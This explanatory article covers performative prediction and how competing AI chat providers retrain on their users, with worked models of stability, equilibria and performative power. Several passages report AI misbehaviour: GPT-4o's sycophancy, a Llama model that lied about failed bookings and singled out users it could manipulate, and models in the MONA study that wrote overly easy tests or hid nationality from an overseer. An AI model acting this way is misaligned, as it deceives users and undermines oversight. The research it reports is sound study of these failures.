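# Competing AI providers that retrain on the same users: does competition weaken or strengthen the pull toward influencing them?

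## How AI providers learn from the users they serve

Companies that run AI chatbots keep training them after release, and much of the training data comes from users. A provider is a firm that deploys an AI model to users and trains later models on data from those users. In this cycle, called the retraining loop, the provider releases a model, collects users' responses, trains the next model on them, and releases that model.

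A model also affects the people who respond to it, so the data a provider collects about its users partly reflect the last model's effect on them. Computer scientists call this performativity, meaning that a prediction helps to bring about the outcome it predicts. A model influences users when it changes what they want, believe or do, and a retraining loop that rewards such changes can produce models that are good at causing them. Several providers now run these loops on overlapping groups of people, and researchers disagree about whether competition weakens or strengthens the pull toward influence. Their disagreement is easier to follow after seeing how the loop works for one firm.

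### One turn of the loop

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of fifteen successive versions of Meta's language model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight came after.

After each release, Meta logs conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, and sends a varied sample to trained annotators, who rank alternative responses by how engaging they are. The team uses these rankings to train a reward model, which scores responses as an annotator would. It also trains smaller models directly on users' behaviour. One predicts whether a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, and another predicts whether the user will give a thumbs-up. The team then generates several answers to users' prompts, keeps the ones that score well, and trains the next chat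 model on them. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

The last step is an A/B test, a randomised comparison on live users. Typically a tenth of the traffic gets the new model and a tenth keeps the old one. After a week, the team compares the two groups on "breadth", which measures how regularly people engage at all, and "depth", which measures how much they engage when they do. Seven of the eight models released after launch gained on both measures, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12. On prompts from users, the reward model rated it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, yet depth fell by 2.9%. The A/B test revealed that training had fitted the reward model too closely.

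OpenAI's procedure for ChatGPT is broadly similar. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines many reward signals in training, runs safety and quality checks, and then tests a candidate on a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed one such round from interviews with employees. Engineers made many candidates for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH won the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day. Staff who checked its tone thought something was off. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days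 because it was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users more than the facts supported.

### Three ways the data can shift

When ratings or return rates rise after a release, the new model may simply be better. It may also have altered the data.

One possibility is that different people turn up. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. Its recommendations then look more accurate, though no reader has changed. Chatbots face the same kind of turnover. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examines how the prompts a model receives after release drift from those it was trained on, and lists new users as one possible cause. A change in who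 comes can be mistaken for influence on users. Meta's depth measure, for example, averages only over people who engage, so it can rise because casual users have left. The breadth figure is needed to detect this.

People's behavior can also change while their preferences stay the same. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in their survey, *Performative Prediction*, that a video platform prominently displays a clip it predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), each positive decision by a recommender raised the chance of a click by 20%, and each negative decision lowered it by the same amount. The retrained model's predictions drifted away from users' real interests until the error leveled off after about 10,000 steps. A user in that position keeps getting recommendations because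 of past clicks, despite not being interested.

The deepest change a chatbot could make is to what users want and believe, and the evidence that chatbots do this is mixed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people's value priorities shift temporarily after they talk with language models. It cites an earlier experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments did so for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 participants discussed controversial topics with language models, and their opinions barely changed. The models' stated positions changed more, moving toward the participants'. Ordinary conversation may therefore change people's minds little, while a model that tries to persuade them can change their minds for some time, so it matters whether retraining favours models that try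 to persuade users.

### Performative prediction with one provider

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, put this feedback into the standard mathematics of machine learning. The ordinary theory assumes a fixed source of data. Write θ for a model's parameters, z for one data point (a user's characteristics together with what the user does), and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, the size of the model's error on that point. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model through a distribution map D(θ), the rule that says what data users will produce once the provider has deployed θ. The error the provider will actually experience is the performative risk:

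PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model affects PR(θ) in two ways, through its error on the data and through its influence on what the data are. Repeated retraining ignores the second effect. At each round, the provider takes the data produced under the current model, D(θₜ), and picks as θₜ₊₁ whichever model fits those data best. If the process settles, it reaches a performatively stable point, which is a model that already best fits the data it brings about. This differs from a performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest PR(θ) when its own effect on the data is included.

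Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin, which can be read as a small recommender. Users come in two types, X = +1 and X = −1. The model predicts that a user will click with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real difference between the types and ε is how strongly the prediction shifts behaviour. Retraining follows the rule θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at zero, θ goes to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that point, the model correctly predicts that 75% of the first type will click.

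The performative optimum in the same example is μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. That model predicts that 83% of the first type will click, but only about 77% do. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable solution's, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make users' behaviour more lopsided and so easier to predict. The optimum and the stable solution are the same only when ε is zero.

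Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts that name what is going on. If φ is the model now in use, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on users as they are now, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in error that comes from moving users to a new distribution, and reducing it is steering. In the coin example, going from the stable point to the optimum raises the error on present data by about 0.007 and lowers it by about 0.011 through the change in users. All of the gain is steering. A provider that looked only at the data in hand would turn the move down. (How far a provider can move its users at all is its performative power, which depends on their alternatives.)

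Repeated retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point when the loss is smooth and strongly convex, roughly a bowl with definite curvature, and when small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Under closely related conditions, all stable points and optima lie near one another, so the difference between them hardly matters when the model has little influence on the data. Large language models do not have convex losses, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of the mechanism than as a prediction about any chatbot.

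*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) covers strong influence. Suppose the average time people spend on a video is αf\* + βh, where f\* is a stable signal such as the video's quality, h is the platform's own prediction, and β is the strength of the feedback. The stable point is αf\*/(1 − β). At β = 0.8, the prediction is five times what the stable signal alone would produce, and it is correct because the platform's promotion supplies the other four fifths of the viewing. When β is above 1, plain retraining diverges. Hardt proved that a large enough penalty on big predictions makes it converge to a point still proportional to the stable signal.

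This result is reassuring because it means retraining can recover real quality under heavy feedback, but it weakens when the feedback differs from item to item. Each video's stable signal is then divided by its own 1 − β. A video with a signal of 1 and feedback of 0.5 gets a stable prediction of 2, while one with half the signal and feedback of 0.8 gets 2.5. The worse video ranks higher because its audience responds more to promotion. Retraining can thus favour whatever moves users most, even if no one compares how different models would move them.

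### How selection can favour influence without intent

An A/B test does make that comparison. It gives competing models to separate groups of users and later measures each model on responses that the model itself has helped to produce. In the theory's terms, it estimates something like PR(θ) for every candidate, with engagement in place of prediction error, and both learning and steering count toward the score. If a candidate shifts its users toward easier requests or more favourable ratings, it scores better and the provider keeps it, even if nobody intended the shift or knows about it.

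Krueger and colleagues first demonstrated this effect. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". By their definition, a learner has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would improve performance, and the incentive is hidden as long as the training method does not lead the learner to act on it. They built very small test environments to find out which training methods keep the incentive hidden. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers the present reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. Training counted only the present reward, so the agent should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

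They then wrapped the same training in an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward was unchanged. Learners that had made the sacrifice earlier were benefiting from it by the time they were scored, so the outer loop copied them. Q-learning, a common algorithm, also drifted into cooperation in three of five runs without any selection between learners.

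The same paper tests the idea in a simulated news recommender. Displaying an article raised a user's interest in similar articles and changed how likely that type of user was to come back. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the user base changed faster. The simulation had the shift built in, so the experiment shows only that selection can enlarge it, and selection did so only among learners with accuracy above 60%. One remedy, rotating learners among copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions, worked in the small tests but failed in the recommender.

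Experiments with language models have since shown more directly what user feedback rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. In another scenario, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as take up smoking, and gave higher ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. When only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, it learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change.

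Other language models played the users here, and Williams and colleagues call the smoking scenario unrealistic. The finding about the 2% is harder to dismiss, because it depends on only a few real people whose ratings reward bad advice. The difference would barely show in an average over all users.

### Myopic training and the choice between releases

One proposed safeguard is myopic training, which rewards a model for its results on present data and gives no credit for effects on future data. If training never uses users' later ratings, it cannot reinforce the model for changing users so that they give higher ratings later.

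Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a version of this at Google DeepMind on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow later. Their myopic method credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of whether it seems useful for later steps. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that poor code would pass them. Under the myopic method it did not, and its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

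A second task shows how the protection can fail. The model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training, unlike myopic training, taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's judgment with a score based on the result of a decision that a frozen copy of a model made from the summary. The model again learned to encode nationality, although training was still myopic.

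Meta's procedure has some of the same structure. Its reinforcement learning takes a fixed stretch of conversation and scores one reply, so its horizon is about as short as training allows. But Meta decides whether to release a model based on a week of actual engagement. The team also switched to a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm after it produced better engagement in A/B tests. The choice among training runs can therefore favor effects that last beyond one reply, even when each run scores only single replies.

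How much this matters depends on how strong the selection is. Picking the best of eight candidates supplies only three bits of information, far too little to build a strategy for changing people, and a one-week test cannot reward influence that takes months to have an effect. But if training has already produced candidates that differ in such a strategy, selection only has to choose among them, and OpenAI's candidates in April 2025 evidently differed in flattery. Myopic training does not prevent this, because users can reward a flattering reply with a thumbs-up immediately; Farquhar and colleagues list sycophancy among the problems their method cannot solve. The HH episode also doesn't show whether the test rewarded learning what users wanted or changing it. Users may have liked flattery all along, or a few days of it may have changed what they came back for, and the return rate would look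 the same in both cases.

All of this assumes one provider whose users respond to one model. When several providers serve the same people, each provider's data depend on every model in use. A user whom one assistant has made more credulous or impatient brings that trait to the next assistant, where it affects another firm's ratings and A/B tests. The user can also leave, and a rival then gets the benefit of any steering. Do several retraining loops running on the same users still settle at a stable point, and does a provider gain more or less from steering there than it would alone?

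## A formal model of several providers retraining at once

Whether several retraining loops settle depends on how strongly all the models together move their users. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, showed this by extending the single-provider theory to any number of firms. Each of n providers chooses the parameters of its own model, xᵢ, and the list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) describes every model now in use. Provider i learns from data points zᵢ, which come from a distribution Dᵢ(x). With one provider, the distribution map took one model as its input. Here it takes all of them, so a firm can see its data change when it has released nothing new. The loss it expects is

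Lᵢ(x) = E[ℓᵢ(xᵢ; zᵢ)], with zᵢ drawn from Dᵢ(x).

In this version, rivals affect a provider only through its data. Narang and colleagues treat that as the usual case, though their theory also covers losses that depend directly on rivals' models.

The firms may all see the same data or different data. Mapping apps, for instance, all observe the same travel times, which depend on the routes that all the apps recommend. Ride-hailing platforms each see their own demand, but passengers compare prices, so one platform's prices shift the other's demand. AI assistants probably fall somewhere between, since each has its own users but many people use more than one. The map Dᵢ covers everything users might do in response, including leaving, without explaining any of it. (Models in which users choose a provider fill in that part, and they come later.)

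### Stable equilibrium and Nash equilibrium

In a performatively stable equilibrium, each provider's model is already the best fit to the data that all the models together produce. This extends the idea of a stable point from one provider to several.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of models where no provider can lower its loss Lᵢ by changing only its own model. Retraining treats the data as fixed, but here each provider accounts for how users would respond if it changed its model.

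The slope of a provider's loss shows the difference. If provider i adjusts its parameters slightly, Lᵢ changes at the rate Pᵢ + Qᵢ, where

Pᵢ = the change in loss from altering the model while the data stay as they are,

Qᵢ = the change in loss from the data's response, while the model being scored stays as it is.

Pᵢ is the fitting term and Qᵢ is the steering term. They are the slopes of the two parts, learning and steering, into which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk. Repeated retraining drives every Pᵢ to zero and ignores Qᵢ. With convex losses, a stable equilibrium is a point where every Pᵢ is zero, while at a Nash equilibrium every sum Pᵢ + Qᵢ is zero. (Both statements assume that no model sits at the edge of its permitted range.)

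With several providers, the two terms leave out some of the influence, because Qᵢ covers provider i's effect on its own data but not on its rivals' data. Narang and colleagues therefore use a third benchmark, the social optimum, which minimises the sum of all the providers' losses. Despite its name, this benchmark doesn't count losses to users.

They compared all three in a simulation based on Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. Two platforms set prices at eleven locations, and they assumed that a 50% price rise would cut demand by 75%. The platforms' combined revenue was lower at the stable equilibrium than at the Nash equilibrium, which came slightly closer to the social optimum. Ignoring Qᵢ therefore cost the platforms some revenue, which gives them a reason to take it into account. The simulation did not measure whether passengers were better off.

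### When retraining settles

Narang and colleagues found that one number determines whether repeated retraining by all the providers is sure to converge:

ρ = √( Σᵢ (βᵢγᵢ/α)² ).

- α is the curvature of the losses. It measures how steeply a provider's loss rises as its model moves away from the best fit.
- βᵢ is the sensitivity of provider i's training to its data, measured as the change in the slope of its loss when a data point moves by one unit.
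- γᵢ is the sensitivity of provider i's users, or how far its data distribution moves when the models in use move by one unit. The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein-1 or "earth mover's" distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

The ratio βᵢγᵢ/α limits how far provider i's next model can move when the current models move by one unit, and ρ combines these limits for all the providers.

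If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Suppose two copies of the market start with different models, x and x′, and each retrains once. Provider i's data differ between the copies by at most γᵢ times the distance between x and x′, so the slope of its loss differs by at most βᵢγᵢ times that distance. The curvature α limits how far a best fit can move in response to a given change in slope. Combined across all providers, these bounds imply that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between the copies by at most ρ. With ρ at 0.5, the distance at least halves every round. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, all starting points therefore converge to a single point that retraining leaves unchanged.

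Each provider fits its own data, so it doesn't need to know anything about its rivals for this to work. It also doesn't have to train to completion every time. If ρ is below 1, small training steps on fresh samples bring the models close to the stable equilibrium, apart from some sampling noise.

### A worked example

The following example is this reference's own illustration. Suppose n providers each predict how many requests a day a typical user will make to AI assistants, and each designs its product around its prediction. A provider that expects frequent use adds reminders and suggestions, which lead people to use assistants more. Provider i's prediction is xᵢ, and the average number of requests is

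m = a + b(x₁ + … + xₙ).

Here a is what people would do if the predictions had no effect, and b is each provider's influence. The loss is half the squared gap between xᵢ and a user's actual number of requests, so retraining sets every xᵢ to the latest m.

With this loss, α and βᵢ are both 1. If all n predictions rise by the same small amount s, behaviour rises by nbs and the list of predictions moves a distance of s√n, so γᵢ is b√n. The formula then gives ρ = √(n × b²n) = nb.

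Let a = 1 and b = 0.2. Two providers that start from zero predict 1, then 1.4, then 1.56, and approach a/(1 − nb), or about 1.67. At that point both predictions are right on average, and 0.67 of the 1.67 daily requests happen because of them. More providers with the same individual influence push the result higher:

| Providers | ρ | Predictions in the first three rounds | Where retraining leads |
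|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1, 1.2, 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1, 1.4, 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1, 1.8, 2.44 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1, 2, 3 | no limit |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64 | no limit |

With five providers there is no stable point, because a prediction would have to equal itself plus one. With six providers there is a stable point at −5, but retraining moves the predictions away from it.

Real habits have limits, so suppose no prediction can go above 10. Six providers then reach 10 by the seventh round and stay there, while their users make 13 requests a day. This is also a stable equilibrium, because no permitted prediction fits better. At a stable equilibrium, retraining no longer changes the models, but the models may still be influencing users a great deal.

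In the table, each new provider adds its full influence to that of the others. People may instead divide a fixed amount of attention among the assistants they use, which would keep the total influence, B = nb, constant. If B is 0.4, two providers with an influence of 0.2 each produce the sequence 1, 1.4, 1.56, and so do six providers with an influence of 0.067 each. The number of providers then makes no difference to stability. The effect of adding providers therefore depends on whether someone who uses three assistants is influenced more in total than someone who uses one, which can't be determined from the model.

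A ρ above 1 does not prove that retraining will fail to converge. Suppose nine providers have separate users, and each has an influence of 0.5 on its own. Each provider's loop then converges, halving its distance from the stable point every round. But γᵢ is 0.5 for each, so ρ is √9 × 0.5, or 1.5. The formula combines the providers' sensitivities even when they share no users, so it overstates the risk of instability in markets with little overlap. It is exact when all the providers share the same users and push them in the same direction, as in the table.

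In this example, the stable equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, because steering could help a provider only by reducing its average error, which is already zero. The next section changes this by giving providers a reason to want more use.

### Why Nash equilibria need stronger conditions

Finding a stable equilibrium requires each provider's loss to be well behaved on fixed data. A Nash equilibrium depends on Lᵢ itself, in which the data change with the model, and this can turn a bowl-shaped loss into one with several dips. A provider may then be at a point where no small change to its model would lower its loss but a large one would. There may also be several Nash equilibria, or none.

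Narang and colleagues rule this out by requiring ρ to be below ½ and adding a condition on the steering effects. For a single provider, this condition is that the expected loss of any fixed model must be a convex function of the model in use. For several providers, it becomes monotonicity, the equivalent requirement on all their slopes together. There is then a single Nash equilibrium, and gradient methods can find it. They show that an example with competing election forecasters meets the added condition if the rivals' effects on each forecaster's data are small compared with its own. That assumption is natural for firms with mostly separate audiences, but less so for assistants that share many users.

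Providers also need more information to reach a Nash equilibrium. A provider can calculate the fitting term from data it already has, but to calculate Qᵢ it must know how users would respond to models it has not released. One method needs only the losses measured after small random changes to the models, but the number of rounds grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of parameters and ε is the acceptable squared error. For a model with a billion parameters, d² is 10¹⁸. In a second method, the number of rounds grows only with d/ε, but users' responses must be linear in the models and each provider must know its own effect. A third method achieves a similar rate by estimating the effects as it runs, comparing the data under slightly different models.

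An A/B test is a crude form of that comparison, so real providers are likely to end up somewhere between the two equilibria. Their training follows Pᵢ, while their choice of which model to release also depends partly on Qᵢ.

### Cautious updates, overshooting and chaos

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies providers that all predict the same outcome and update their models gradually. Its motivating example is hedge funds forecasting a price that their own trades affect. Each fund has an influence λᵢ, which can stand for its capital, and the collective influence L is the sum of these. A higher prediction lowers the outcome, unlike in the example of the assistants. Traffic forecasts can work this way, since drivers avoid a road that an app predicts will be busy.

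Each model in their study is a set of weights that add up to one. After every round, a provider multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the slope of its error, then rescales the weights. The learning rate, η, controls the size of the change. Under mild conditions there is exactly one stable point, which also minimises the providers' total error. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in this setting the point remains stable even when each provider accounts for its own effect on the data. Learning and steering therefore have the same stable point, and the only difficulty is reaching it.

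Piliouras and Yu proved that the providers converge if their learning rates are small enough relative to their influence. But for any fixed learning rate, however small, there are settings with just two weights in which a large enough collective influence makes the process chaotic. In the sense they use, two markets that start almost alike can keep moving apart and coming arbitrarily close again forever. Adding providers can cause this chaos if each one adds to L.

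In one simulation, L was 14, the learning rate was 0.05, and the stable point was at a weight of 0.7. The weight and the error jumped around unpredictably for all 100 rounds. The weight still did so when the providers had to estimate the slopes from small samples. With lower learning rates, the weight converged to 0.7. According to the paper's formula, the stable point attracts nearby models in this case only if the learning rate is below about 0.032.

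The trouble arises because all the providers see the same error and correct it at once, so together they overshoot. This also happens in the example of the assistants if b is negative. With six providers and b = −0.2, full retraining gives predictions of 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, and the swings keep growing. If each provider moves only halfway to its new best fit, the predictions go 0.5, 0.45, 0.455 and settle.

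When users move towards the predictions, slower updates delay the predictions' growth but don't stop it. With six providers and b = +0.2, full retraining makes each rise 1.2 times the one before. If the providers move only a tenth of the way each time, each rise is still 1.02 times the one before, so the predictions grow without limit. Recommender systems that increase interest in what they display have this kind of feedback, so the reassuring half of Piliouras and Yu's result does not apply to them.

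### Newer results with weaker assumptions

In practice, a provider can't calculate ρ because it doesn't know the distribution map. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, replaced the product βᵢγᵢ with a quantity that providers can estimate. It is the largest ratio, seen during retraining, of the change in the slope of a provider's loss to the change in the models in use. This drops the assumption that the slope of the loss varies smoothly with the data. The curvature requirement stays, and retraining converges if α is larger than the combined sensitivity. If it isn't, their algorithm changes the loss functions to increase α. In simulated markets for forecasts, crude oil and rides, the algorithm converged faster and to lower losses than five other methods.

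But the extra curvature makes the predictions less accurate. In the example with six assistants, adding a penalty of xᵢ²/4 to each loss lowers ρ from 1.2 to 0.8. The predictions then settle at 3.33, while users make 5 requests a day. The market is stable only because every provider keeps predicting too few requests, and any provider that dropped the penalty would predict its users better than its rivals. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, that such penalties can remove the equilibria being sought.

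Their own results cover the case where ρ exceeds 1. They proved that, for a single provider, finding even an approximately stable model is then PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. No efficient method is known for either problem. This holds for ρ only slightly above 1, and even for squared error with users who respond linearly. A market with one provider is a special case of a market with several, so the general problem with several providers is at least as hard. The difficulty comes from having many parameters that affect one another. With one number per provider, as in the example, one can solve for the stable point by hand.

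*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) keeps the condition on ρ and examines how accurately providers can find the equilibrium from limited data. It shows how to put confidence intervals around the retrained models. The intervals account for sampling error that accumulates over rounds, since a model trained on an unrepresentative sample influences the next sample.

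In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop every assumption about how users respond. Responses can then be abrupt. For example, some schools offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can determine whether a student gets help. In such cases there may be no stable model. In their example, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is at most ½ and 0 when it is higher, so the prediction of a model retrained on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

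Their solution is to look for a stable mixture of models. The mixture gives equal weight to every model a provider has used, and it is stable if no single replacement would have had a lower average loss on the data those models produced. In the case just described, a provider that retrains on all past outcomes, not just the latest, moves towards ½, and the mixture of its models becomes stable.

The general result uses regret, which is the difference between a provider's total loss over time and the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. An algorithm has "no regret" if this difference, averaged over the rounds, shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo proved that if every provider uses a no-regret algorithm, the mixture over their joint history becomes stable, for any number of providers and any strength of influence. The proof no longer requires smoothness, strong convexity or the condition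 on ρ. A similar result holds for one provider when users respond to the whole history of its models, not just the current one, which is more realistic for habits and beliefs.

The guarantee is limited for chatbots. Farina and Perdomo derive it for algorithms that have low regret on convex losses, and the losses of language models aren't convex. The mixture is also an average over past rounds, so individual models may keep changing. To use the mixture, all the providers would have to go back to their models from the same randomly chosen round. A stable mixture can still be a bad one. The six assistants stuck at the limit of 10 are stable by this definition, and Farina and Perdomo point to worst cases in which a stable solution has the highest possible performative risk.

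Assistants also hold conversations, in which one reply affects what happens next. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) extends the theory to models that act over many steps. Mandal finds that, without any assumptions about users or rivals, every provider can reach local stability, where small changes to its behaviour bring no gain. However, mixtures no longer guarantee global stability, where no change of any size brings a gain.

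In Mandal's counterexample, one player takes a series of steps, choosing between two actions at each. A second player decides which action is safe for the whole run, picking each one half the time. Suppose there are ten steps, and the unsafe action ends the run 40% of the time. A player who chooses at random at every step reaches the end about 11% of the time, and changing the odds at any one step makes no difference. A player who picks one action and sticks to it reaches the end about 50% of the time. By analogy, a provider might gain nothing from changing any single reply but a lot from following one strategy through a whole conversation, so large gains from steering users could remain even when the chatbots are locally stable.

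Mandal recovers global stability, up to a remaining error, in potential games, where a single function tracks how much any player gains by changing its own behaviour. The error is larger when the models in use shift that function more. Piliouras and Yu's forecasters have such a function because they are all predicting the same thing. It is less clear that firms competing for the same subscribers would have one.

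All of these stability guarantees leave out Qᵢ, which is how much a provider could gain by steering users. Its size depends on how much a provider can influence people who also use a competitor or could switch to one.

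## The view that competition weakens each provider's power to steer users

A provider can profit from steering only if changing its model changes what its users do. If those users have good alternatives, any one provider's changes should matter less to them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this idea into a set of theorems, which together make the best case that competition moves providers from steering back towards learning.

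### What a provider can gain by steering

Performative power is the largest average change in users that one provider can cause by changing its model. For N users,

P = sup_f (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is the data that user u produces now, and z_f(u) is what the same user would produce if the provider released model f instead. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, E averages over chance, and "sup" picks out the model with the largest effect among those the provider could release. (This P is unrelated to the fitting term Pᵢ of the previous section.)

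The person applying the definition chooses what z records, such as hours of use, purchases or a score for some belief. Suppose z is daily hours of use, and a new model would add an hour for half the users and take away half an hour for the rest. The average change is then 0.75 hours, because increases and decreases don't cancel. P is at least 0.75 hours, and it is larger if some other model would produce a larger average change.

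Hardt and colleagues proved that P limits the profit from steering. Let θ_L be the model that best fits the data from some past release, and θ_O the performative optimum. Then

PR(θ_L) ≤ PR(θ_O) + 4·L_z·P,

where L_z is the most that a model's loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. To see why, note that no model can move users further than P from where they are now, so the data under any two models are at most 2P apart. Moving a model from one set of data to another therefore changes its loss by at most 2·L_z·P. On the past data, θ_L does at least as well as θ_O. Each of them may do better or worse by 2·L_z·P on the data it brings about itself, which gives the factor of four.

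If P is zero, a provider can do no better than fit its users as they are, so an A/B test would have no steering to select for. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a provider to a price taker, which is a firm too small to affect the market price, and a provider with a positive P to a price maker. They note that the bound can be loose, so a provider with a lot of power may still gain little from using it.

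### Many firms, or a cartel

With several providers, the theorem applies to each one separately. At a Nash equilibrium, a provider's loss exceeds the best-fitting model's loss by at most L_z times the provider's power. If every provider has little power, the equilibrium looks like an ordinary market in which predictions don't affect anyone.

Hardt and colleagues then let the number of firms, C, grow. Each user picks a firm at random, all the firms have the same loss function, and together they have as much influence as a monopoly. When one firm changes its model, a given user's data change with probability 1/C. As C grows, a symmetric equilibrium, in which every firm uses the same model, approaches a performatively stable point. Each firm can still steer users, but it gains almost nothing by doing so because so little of the data responds to its model.

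A monopoly serving the same users picks the performative optimum, and so does a cartel, because its members' power adds up. Hardt and colleagues mention that rivals with the same large shareholders could act as a cartel. Systems that learned to coordinate could also do so.

### The example with a reason to steer

In the earlier example, where predictions raised the number of requests users made each day, m, providers had no reason to steer. Now let each provider also gain c for every unit of m. The money might come from subscriptions or from promoting products. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) covers both payments by advertisers and a platform's promotion of its own products. Provider i now minimises

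½(xᵢ − m)² − cm.

If it raises its prediction by a small amount s, users make bs more requests, which earns it cbs. The gap between its prediction and m widens by (1 − b)s, which costs it (xᵢ − m)(1 − b)s in accuracy. It stops when the cost equals the gain, and its prediction then exceeds m by

δ = cb/(1 − b).

This is how far the provider leans beyond what users' behaviour reveals they want. The table gives the results for a = 1, c = 1 and a total influence B of 0.5, divided equally among the providers.

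| Market | Lean, δ | Each provider's prediction | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers that only learn | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Monopoly | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Two independent providers | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Five independent providers | 0.11 | 2.22 | 2.11 |
| Five coordinated providers | 1 | 4 | 3 |

As the number of providers grows, the profit from steering falls faster than the lean. A provider that steers while its rivals only learn gains δ²/2, which is 0.5 for a monopoly, 0.056 for one of two firms and 0.006 for one of five. With a gain as small as 0.006, a provider might not bother to find out how its users would respond to steering.

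Even with many providers, people make two requests a day, compared with one if the predictions had no effect. Competition removes the influence that comes from steering, but the influence that comes from retraining on influenced data remains, because no single provider can remove it and none is trying to.

The result also depends on how the influence divides. The 1/C in Hardt and colleagues' model is an average over everyone, including people who use other providers. If five providers each have users who use no other provider, and each trains and tests only on its own users, then each behaves as a monopoly. Each has an influence of 0.5 over its own data and a lean of 1, and its users make three requests a day.

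People who use several assistants may also be influenced more in total. If each provider keeps an influence of 0.2 no matter how many rivals it has, its lean stays at 0.25. Steering then raises daily requests from 1.25 to 1.31 with one provider, and from 5 to 6 with four, because each provider's lean feeds into the other providers' data. Competition dilutes steering as in the table only if providers share their users and the total influence they can have on those users is limited.

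### Why two firms can be enough

This section has not yet covered the possibility that users leave a provider that steers them too hard. Hardt and colleagues include this possibility in a model of strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. For example, video creators may alter their videos so that a platform will recommend them.

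Suppose that a recommendation is worth $100 to a creator and the best alternative is worth $90. The surplus, Δγ, is $10, and the creator will spend no more than that on meeting the platform's standards. This gives the bound

P ≤ 2LΔγ,

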